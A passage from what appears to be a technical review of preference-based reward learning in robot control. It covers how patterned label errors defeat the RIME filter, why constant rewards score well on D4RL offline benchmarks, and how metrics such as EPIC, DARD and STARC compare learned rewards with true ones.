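| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Distance and margin | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |
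| Encoded distance and margin | 829 | 84 | 569 | 251 | 523 | 120 |
| Torque and margin | 728 | 90 | 522 | 79 | 478 | 58 |

The same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage. With 40% of labels wrong on HalfCheetah, the return was 270 when the errors depended on distance, but the robot barely moved when they also depended on margin. The spread was wider on Button Press, where returns at the same error rate ranged from 68 with margin errors to 2,907 with errors based on how far the robot's gripper moved. Random errors gave a return of 1,238.

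A mixture did the most damage in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate. However, the torque mixture had an advantage because Li and colleagues tried several weightings and chose one for each task and error rate, while they weighted the other two mixtures evenly.

### Why close pairs can be harmless or disastrous

Two clips that show nearly the same movement usually earn nearly the same true reward. Suppose one Walker clip earns 40 points and another earns 39.8. If a wrong label makes the reward model rank the second higher, the agent loses 0.2 points by following that ranking. This is probably why distance errors tended to be mild on Walker and HalfCheetah.

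Margin errors fall on pairs of clips that the reward model scores as close, even if their true rewards are far apart and the model has not yet learned the difference. A wrong label then teaches the model the opposite of what it needed to learn. Random errors at 40% leave 60% of labels correct for every kind of pair, but margin errors at 40% make every label wrong on the 40% of pairs the model scores as closest, so no correct labels in that group can offset them.

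RIME's filter can do little about this. If the model rates a pair at about 50%, the loss is about 0.69 whichever clip the label favours. That is below the final thresholds on both Walker and Button Press, so the filter accepts the wrong labels as trustworthy. Once the model has learned them, correct labels start to produce high losses, and the filter may discard those instead.

The comparison with unfiltered methods on HalfCheetah fits this explanation. It covered PEBBLE and two methods built on it: RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward networks disagree, and SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs. The table shows returns with 40% label errors.

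| Error type | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Distance and margin | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME did best with random errors and worst with the two patterns, where the unfiltered methods still learned something.

### How strong the evidence is

Li and colleagues reported that patterned errors were harder than random ones in 83% of comparisons (20 of 24) at a 10% error rate. The comparisons covered eight patterns on each of three tasks. All eight patterns on a task are compared with the same random-error result, which averages only five runs, so one lucky set of runs would tilt eight comparisons at once. Patterned errors were harder in all 16 comparisons on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but in only 4 of 8 on Walker. The overall share was 46% at a 20% error rate, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Chance is the only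 obvious explanation for this fall and rise.

The Walker results are the least reliable. The two studies should get similar results with random errors, because Li and colleagues followed RIME's set-up with the same number of labels. They roughly agree on HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate (247 in the original study, 309 in the later one) and on Quadruped at 30% (301 and 313). On Walker, the original study reported 741 at 30% and 498 at 40%, while the later one found 363 and 120.

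The most surprising result in the 2026 study was that worst-case errors did less harm than random errors on Walker at every rate, even though they were designed to slip past the filter. At a 30% error rate, for example, the return was 550 with worst-case errors and 363 with random ones. Li and colleagues concluded that a filter's effectiveness depends on the task. Another possibility is that their random-error runs on Walker were unusually poor. Their worst-case returns were lower than the random-error returns that Cheng and colleagues reported at all four rates. This isn't proof, because whatever lowered Li and colleagues' random-error results may have lowered their worst-case results too. On the other two tasks, worst-case errors were generally more harmful than random ones.

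Li and colleagues also reported that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Their tables of final returns give lower figures. Leaving out the worst case, RIME did not come first in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). The published percentages may be based on whole learning curves, not only the end of training.

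If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time in either set of figures. By that standard, RIME did better than its rivals on Walker and Quadruped even with patterned errors, and worse only on HalfCheetah. The results support the claim that a filter designed for random errors can fail badly on some patterns, but they don't show that filtering is usually a mistake.

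### Language models as teachers

Some researchers have replaced the human labeller with a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text. These models' mistakes are not random. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, to compare images from two tasks: CartPole, where the agent must keep a pole upright on a cart, and Soccer, where a robot arm must move a ball into a goal. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels with random errors at the same rate as each model's.

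| Task and model size | Labels wrong | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 1% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's CartPole labels were barely more accurate than chance, but the agent learned far more from them than from labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of the errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle. The labelling model was still correct on the informative pairs, such as an upright pole and a falling one, and the reward model could learn from those.

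The advantage did not hold at lower error rates. The middle-sized model got only 7% of CartPole labels wrong, but its agent did worse than one trained with 7% random errors. The larger models had just one run each, so the difference may be due to chance. No agent solved Soccer. In one example, a model missed that the ball was already in the goal and reported it as out of view. This was a different kind of mistake, because the two images differed in the detail that mattered.

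Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, found similar error rates with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It mislabelled 36.4% of pairs on a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, and up to half on button-pressing and hammering tasks. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash are old models by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a current model would label the same clips.

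### Other ways of resisting errors

TREND replaces RIME's single filter with three reward models that filter labels for one another. Each model selects the 60% of labels in a batch that best fit its predictions and passes them to the next model for training. A model that has learned from some wrong labels therefore doesn't select its own training data. The method also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations.

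With 40% random label errors, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. Much of this success came from the demonstrations. On Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model check alone reached about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised that to about 90%. With Gemini's labels, TREND also reached about 90% on the drawer task, but it struggled on the two tasks where up to half of the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues could not include TREND in their comparison because its code was not public.

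*Similarity as Reward Alignment* splits the pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected ones, trains a network to tell the sets apart, and rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred set. It doesn't judge individual labels, but a few mislabelled clips have little effect on what the preferred set has in common. On a fixed dataset of Hopper runs with human labels, its score fell from 85 to 83 when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random, and to 66 when they flipped 40%. A conventional reward model's score fell from 74 to 50 with 20% flipped.

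Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, used the identity of the labeller. Their method learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each person $k$ along with the reward model, and multiplies it by the difference in predicted reward in the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k d}}$$

A positive trust value keeps a person's labels as given, a value near zero gives them little weight, and a negative value reverses them. Reversing every trust value and every reward fits the labels equally well, so the method needs most labellers to be reliable. In simulations that met this condition, it chose the correct direction over the reversed one about 99% of the time. It also beat PEBBLE and RIME on four control tasks. Because each trust value applies to a person rather than a kind of clip, the method would help little if everyone misjudged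 the same clips.

RIME and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* need no advance information about which labels are suspect, and both were tested mainly on random errors. In tests on Walker, Li and colleagues instead assumed they knew that the errors fell on similar clips, and trained on only the least similar pairs. When they also knew how many labels were wrong, this beat plain RIME at every error rate, and at high rates discarding half of the labels helped. Using this method requires knowing what kind of mistakes the labellers make.

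### What is known about people's mistakes

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites 5% to 38% as a realistic range for how often people get comparisons wrong. Researchers know much less about which comparisons people get wrong, and that determines how much harm the errors do.

A few observations suggest that human labelling errors tend to occur on similar clips. *CLARIFY* starts from earlier experiments in which people struggled to choose between clips that looked alike. The crowd labels that Metcalf and colleagues collected also did worse than simulated ones late in training, when the remaining differences were small. If most human errors are of this kind, they may do less damage than the same number of random errors.

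*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward on two datasets in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs on one dataset and 55% on the other. Careless mistakes can push the error rate towards 50% but not past it, so a rate of 60% suggests that the labellers were judging by a different standard from the reward. The study described this as noise and imitated it with random errors on Quadruped, but random errors would not reproduce a consistent disagreement.

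The problem also affects chatbots. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), people comparing chatbot answers disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and learning from such errors remains an open challenge. For control tasks, Cheng and colleagues called for simulated errors closer to real human ones, and Li and colleagues plan user studies to measure how often non-experts make the mistakes simulated in their work.

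## Tests on fixed datasets, and the check that they need

In most of the experiments so far, the agent was still learning while the labels came in. That makes human labels hard to reuse, so many researchers now test reward models with offline learning, in which every method trains on the same recorded runs. People can label the runs once for all methods, and no untrained robot has to act by trial and error. The drawback as a test is that recordings already contain a lot of information about how to behave, and on some datasets an agent does well whatever reward it gets.

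### How an offline test works

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, follow the usual procedure:

1. People compare pairs of clips from the recording, and a reward model trains on their labels.
2. The reward model predicts a reward for every step in the recording, and the predictions replace the true rewards.
3. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled recording.
4. The policy acts in the simulator, where the true reward grades it.

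The labels cover little of the data. People who compare 100 pairs of 100-step clips see at most 20,000 steps, or 2% of a dataset with a million steps.

Most of these tests use D4RL, a collection of datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah take their names from the agent that made them:

- Random comes from an untrained agent.
- Medium comes from an agent whose training stopped partway.
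- Medium-replay holds everything that the medium agent did while it was learning.
- Expert comes from a fully trained agent.
- Medium-expert combines equal amounts of medium and expert data.

D4RL converts returns to a common scale, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

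For HalfCheetah, the reference returns are about −280 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert. An agent with a return of 4,096 therefore scores 100 × (4,096 + 280)/(12,135 + 280), or about 35. An agent that beats the reference expert scores above 100.

A score of zero on this scale is very easy to beat. In Hopper, the reference returns for scores of 0 and 100 are about −20 and 3,234, so a robot that stands still for a whole episode and earns 1,000 scores 31.

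### Training on a constant reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether training on the D4RL datasets requires an informative reward. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and then trained the agent as usual. They had reason to suspect that an informative reward might be unnecessary, because Pedro Freire and colleagues had reported in 2020 that a constant reward of +1 or −1 was often enough to imitate an agent on standard tasks.

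The table gives their results for HalfCheetah and Hopper as plain returns. They did not include Walker2d. The learning algorithm was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), and each return is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
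| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 |

On four of the five Hopper datasets, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one. On HalfCheetah's medium data, replacing the true reward with the constant lowered the D4RL score only from 35 to 34, so a score of 34 with a reward model trained on this dataset would show nothing about the model.

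In Shin and colleagues' tests on expert recordings, agents trained with a constant reward did as well as agents trained with the true one, but neither came close to expert performance. The HalfCheetah agents scored about 500, where an expert scores about 12,000, and the Hopper agents did worse than a robot that stands still. These results support only part of the paper's conclusion that expert recordings need no reward model because a trivial reward often leads to expert performance.

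AWR seems to have performed poorly here, which limits how far the results apply to other algorithms. On Hopper's medium-replay data, it reached a return of 1,046 with the true reward, a D4RL score of 33. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* reports 92 on the same kind of data for a later algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), also with the true reward. An algorithm that learns more from a good reward may lose more when the reward is constant, so the check has to use the same algorithm as the test it is meant to support.

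### Why the reward can matter so little

An agent that learns in the simulator can try an action it has overrated and find out that it was wrong. An offline agent can't. If it overrates an action that the recording never shows, nothing will correct the mistake, and the policy may come to depend on it. Offline algorithms therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions. AWR does this by imitating the recording, with more weight on actions that turned out well. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

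$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \text{data}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Here $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, $V(s)$ is the average return from that situation, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent favours better-than-average actions. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are zero, so every action has weight $e^0 = 1$. The agent then simply imitates the recorded actions, which is known as behavioural cloning. If the recorded agent was good, its imitator will be fairly good too.

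IQL chooses its final policy with the same kind of weighting, so with a zero reward it also imitates the data. Other methods work differently but also keep the policy close to the data, so changing the offline algorithm may change the size of the problem but doesn't remove it.

A constant reward can teach an agent something beyond imitation when episodes can end early. Suppose two recorded Hopper runs pass through similar positions, and one robot falls 50 steps later while the other stays up for 500. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the first return is 39.5 and the second is 99.3. The average is 69.4, so the action that led to the longer run gets a weight above 1 and the other gets a weight below 1. The agent learns to stay up, although the reward doesn't measure balance. With a constant reward of −1, the weights would be reversed and the agent would learn to fall.

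The results fit this explanation. The constant reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, where a fall ends the episode. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, it did so on only three of the five datasets. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their robot tasks to stop the same leak.

### Learned rewards compared with a constant

Shin and colleagues also trained reward models on these datasets, with a perfect simulated teacher. Their method, offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), searches the dataset for pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees, has the teacher label those pairs, and trains the agent on the resulting reward.

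They reported the results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Putting the constant-reward results on that scale gives a direct comparison:

| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, small maze | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | −16 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 95 | 100 |
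| HalfCheetah, medium | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 108 | 98 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 94 |

In the Maze2D tasks, a ball has to roll to a fixed target, but in the recorded data it travels to randomly chosen places. Imitating those movements is useless, so the agent has to learn where the target is, and it evidently learned this from the labels. On Hopper, the learned reward produced a worse agent than the constant reward did, and the same happened on the other three Hopper datasets. Each result averages only three runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Without the first column, a learned reward that reaches 98% of true-reward performance on Hopper would look like a success.

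### Choosing and designing better tests

One remedy is to keep only the datasets on which trivial rewards fail. Shin and colleagues measured how much performance is lost without a proper reward:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\, 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J_{\text{true}}$ is the return with the true reward, and $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst returns among the constant reward, the zero reward and a random policy. The loss is 87% on the small maze, 2.5% on HalfCheetah's medium data and zero on Hopper's. A threshold of 20% left five datasets: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a simulated kitchen, and HalfCheetah's random data.

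Only one MuJoCo running task passed the check, at exactly 20.0%. It is also a poor test because the agent trained on the true reward earned only 11 points, and a HalfCheetah that doesn't move earns 0. The agent had learned little more than to stop moving backwards. None of the ten MuJoCo datasets in the paper's table both needed a good reward and let this algorithm learn to run well.

Their other remedy was to teach behaviour that the recording doesn't contain. They changed CartPole, the pole-balancing task, so that every run lasted 200 steps and its length revealed nothing, then recorded 1,000 random runs. They used labels to teach three behaviours from this same recording. The table shows how many of the 200 steps the agent spent on the behaviour being taught.

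| Behaviour | In the random recording | After training on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning the pole clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning the pole anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

An agent that imitated this recording would behave the same way whichever goal the labeller had in mind. The three agents behaved differently, so the difference must have come from the labels. This design is therefore more convincing than a high score on a single goal, and it needs no hand-written reward.

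Shin and colleagues also recruited six people to provide labels for training the ball to navigate the medium maze. The best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 30.5 for a constant reward. The large gap between the method and the constant reward is good evidence, even in a small study, that the people's labels carried the information about where to go.

### Human labels with added errors

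The check needs only one more set of training runs per dataset, but most recent studies have not done it. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (June 2025) tests its method, SARA, on Hopper and Walker2d, on kitchen tasks and on a robot hand that turns a pen. Experts compared 100 to 500 pairs of clips per dataset to produce the labels, and the researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. They trained the agents with IQL, using eight runs per setting.

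Over 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA beat Preference Transformer, a conventional reward model that takes in the whole clip, in 16 cases and by 5.5 points on average. The study includes agents trained on the true reward but none trained on a constant. It does report how closely each model's predicted reward for single steps correlates with the true reward, and on Walker2d's medium-expert data that comes close to a test with a wrong reward:

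| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer, correlation | Preference Transformer, score | SARA, correlation | SARA, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 110 | 0.84 | 108 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 110 | 0.86 | 109 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109 | 0.81 | 108 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 94 | 0.51 | 109 |

The agent trained on the true reward scored 108. When Preference Transformer's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11, its agent's score hardly changed. Even with a slightly negative correlation, the agent scored 94. Correlation over single steps is a harsh measure, since a model that assigns reward a few steps early will have a low correlation. But a dataset on which rewards of such different quality all lead to scores near 109 can't be used to rank reward models.

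The missing check, a comparison with a constant reward, matters most for the study's transfer experiment. The researchers trained SARA on Hopper labels, copying each joint reading to stand in for Walker2d's second leg as well, then used it to assign rewards to Walker2d's medium-replay dataset. The agent did almost as well as one trained with Walker2d's own labels. Preferences about hopping may carry over to walking, but the result may instead come mostly from the dataset and its early episode endings, in which case a constant reward would have scored about the same.

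### Labels from a crowd

Yuan and colleagues (May 2026) address disagreement between labellers. Their crowdsourced labels for the D4RL tasks come from 100 people, who may care about different things, such as speed or a steady gait. PrefMoE has four reward networks, called experts, and a router that gives each one a weight $g_k$ for the clip in question. The predicted reward is the weighted sum

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\, \hat r_t^{\,k}$$

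where the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on the clip and not on who labelled it, so the model still gives a single answer when two people disagree about the same pair.

The tests cover Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with medium-replay and medium-expert data, two ant-maze tasks and five robot-arm tasks. On the six running tasks, PrefMoE averaged 83.5, calculated from its individual task scores (the paper reports 84.3). The same model with a single expert averaged 77.4, and a simple network that scores each step separately averaged 60.7. With another 30% of labels flipped, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the single-expert version kept 74%.

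There is no constant-reward run, and the scores suggest that one would matter more on some tasks than on others. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the simple network already scored 96, and PrefMoE scored 108. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the scores were 28 and 86, so the choice of reward model clearly made a difference. A constant-reward run would still be useful there. Shin and colleagues' constant-reward agent earned the equivalent of 35 on Hopper medium-replay with a weaker algorithm, so the simple network's reward may have been worse than a constant one.

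*Similarity as Reward Alignment* leaves out the ant-maze tasks because An and colleagues found a bug in how the environment places the goal. After they fixed it, leading offline algorithms scored below 12 even with the true reward. Yuan and colleagues report ant-maze scores of 45 and 65 and don't mention the bug.

### Several users with different goals

Kim and colleagues (July 2026) come closer to the CartPole design, because their 30 simulated users have different preferences about the same recording. For each of four robots, they mixed D4RL's random, medium and expert data in the ratio 1:2:2. Hopper and Walker2d users give different weights to saving energy, staying upright and keeping a regular gait. Each user labelled 50 clips, or 100 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The method, PREC, used two, three or five groups of users, with one policy for each group.

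Each user rates the policy for their group from 0 to 1 by their own standard, and these ratings are used instead of the D4RL score. The researchers report the average rating, the average among the least satisfied 30% of users, and the geometric mean. PREC generally did best on all three, with clean labels and with 16% or 28% of the labels altered. Labels were scarce in these tests, which favours pooling them. When each Hopper user gave 500 labels, training a separate reward model for each user led to higher average ratings.

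A constant reward would produce one policy for all 30 users, so it couldn't satisfy people with opposite tastes. That partly protects the design, but the study doesn't report how well such a policy would do, which makes the ratings hard to interpret. On HalfCheetah, removing both of PREC's main components lowered the average rating only from 0.798 to 0.786, so most of that rating may come from the recorded data.

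### Labels that include the strength of a preference

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, changed the labels instead of the reward model. An ordinary label records which clip is better but not by how much. ResponseRank sorts a batch of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. If $s_j$ is the predicted gap in reward for comparison $j$, the probability that it comes next in the ranking is

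$$P(j) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons not yet ranked, plus a dummy entry with a gap of 0 that always comes last. With predicted gaps of 2 and 1, the probability of the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With only one comparison in the batch, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry rule.

The control experiments used HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker2d and a highway-merging task. A simulated teacher used the true reward to label 5,000 pairs and ranked them by the difference in return within each pair. ResponseRank generally predicted preferences more accurately than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and led to better agents, but with five runs per setting the differences were often within the margin of error. People may also be unable to give as clean a signal as the simulated teacher. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked real comparisons of chatbot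 answers by how long the labeller took, the reward model did worse than one trained on ordinary labels. Ranking the comparisons by how much four labellers agreed improved the reward model by 3 percentage points.

The control agents were compared with agents trained on a Bradley-Terry reward rather than a constant reward. This choice matters most in Walker2d, because its standard version ends the episode when the robot falls.

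## Comparing a reward model with the true reward directly

Evaluating a reward model by training an agent on it is slow, and the result is ambiguous. If the agent does badly, the reward model may be wrong, or the training may have failed to maximise a good reward. If the agent does well, the reward model may still be wrong about everything the agent avoided. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach three places, A, B and C, which its user prefers in that order. A reward model that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A, so it looks perfect. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

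Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure that compares the reward model with the true reward on individual transitions, without training an agent. A transition consists of a situation $s$, an action $a$ and the next situation $s'$.

### When two rewards count as the same

Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to a situation with a higher "potential" $\Phi$ and a matching penalty for moving away. EPIC treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only in these ways:

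$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 near a target and 0 far from it, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. Moving from far to near gives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving back gives a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip gains nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment's dynamics.

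A constant bonus per step is also a kind of shaping, with the same potential in every state. The proof assumes that episodes never end, but episodes of the standard Hopper task can end early, so a constant bonus matters there. EPIC would still give a distance of zero between the rewards with and without the bonus.

### The two steps of EPIC

EPIC first removes the shaping from each reward function. It adds three averages to the reward for a transition:

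$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for situations and actions that the program draws independently at random. In the example above, the shaping bonus for moving from far to near is 9. If both places are equally likely, the average bonus is −5.5 for a step that starts near the target, 4.5 for one that starts far away, and −0.5 overall. The formula gives 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0, so the bonus disappears.

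The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and turn it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0.9 gives √0.05, or about 0.22. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and exactly opposite rewards are 1 apart.

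On a toy task where a point moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training agents on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

They also proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward $\hat R$, then

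$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $G$ is the true return, and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. Either policy makes any given transition at most $K$ times as often as it appears in the sample. With a discount of 0.99, the constant factors alone multiply the distance by 1,600, so the bound guarantees little at the distances that occur in practice. But the loss must still shrink to zero along with the distance, provided that the sample covers the transitions the two policies make.

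### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a ball must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained one reward model by regression on the true rewards, one on simulated preference labels, and two on expert demonstrations. They also wrote a trick reward called Mirage. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from random movement, from an expert, and from a mixture of both. They then trained nine agents per reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

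| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference labels | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, situations only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, situations and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
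| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those a small distance from the true reward gave good returns and those a large distance from it gave bad ones, even with the wall moved. The policies trained alongside the two demonstration-based models had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so both models would have passed the usual test. But new agents trained on these models failed, as did new agents trained on some of the frozen Atari reward models.

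This is good evidence that EPIC can distinguish a working reward model from a broken one, but weak evidence that it can rank two decent ones. The preference model also trained under easy conditions, with five million timesteps of labelled segments, compared with 275,000 in the 2017 Atari experiments.

### The answer depends on the transitions

Mirage shows the main weakness of EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except at one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so on those transitions Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the regression model does. An agent trained on Mirage scores −30.4. Only samples that mixed random and expert movement revealed the problem. Gleave and colleagues recommended samples that cover all plausible transitions, and pointed out that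 any black-box test can evaluate a reward model only on the transitions sampled.

Sampling more widely brings a different problem, because EPIC's averages combine situations at random and so include impossible transitions, such as a robot arm jumping from one position to another in a single step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argued in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is arbitrary on transitions unlike its training data, and that this noise can dominate the comparison. On a version of MuJoCo's Reacher, EPIC put a preference-trained model slightly closer to the true reward than a regression model (0.165 against 0.182). But agents trained on the preference model earned 32.8, while those trained on the regression model earned 82.3.

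Wulfe and colleagues' measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average over plausible next states. It gave distances of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the regression model, ranking the two models correctly. They warned against using DARD where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps and earns a smooth reward for getting closer to its goal. Noise in the reward model is then much larger than the differences between transitions.

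Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also changed the theory in *STARC*. They object that EPIC's bound measures lost return against the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. STARC distances instead limit the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They also have a lower bound, so two rewards that are far apart must disagree seriously about some pair of policies. Two rewards at distance zero rank all policies identically.

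To achieve this, STARC removes one more harmless difference, which is how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action when the average stays the same. One version does so with a value function $V^\pi$, the expected future reward under some fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The program then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. In 49,152 comparisons on small random environments, this version's distances correlated at 0.856 with the return lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

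The advantage is harder to use on MuJoCo. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances, which range from 0 to 2, between the true reward on Reacher and four hand-made rewards. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order is right, but someone who measured 0.90 for a learned reward could not tell whether it was perfect.

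Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, added that estimating value functions brings back much of the computation that a direct comparison should save. Their measure, SRRD, uses simple averages instead, with extra terms to handle small samples. These terms matter on a 10-by-10 grid, for example, which has 10,000 pairs of squares, but where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

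The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. But EPIC's guarantee concerns the best possible policy for each reward, which a real agent may never find. EPIC also deliberately ignores reward shaping, which an agent with limited training time may depend on.

A small distance from the true reward is also informative only to the extent that the true reward measures the intended behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied language models that write rewards as code and revise them after seeing how agents trained on them perform. In tests on simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped while facing backwards or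 rocked in place earned about as much.

### Accurate reward models that train bad agents

All of these distances require the true reward, whereas pair accuracy needs only held-out comparisons, so it is the easiest measure to report. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how informative it is in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They recorded runs by an expert agent that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, and used the true reward to label pairs of runs without errors. They then trained a reward model on the labels and an agent on the reward model.

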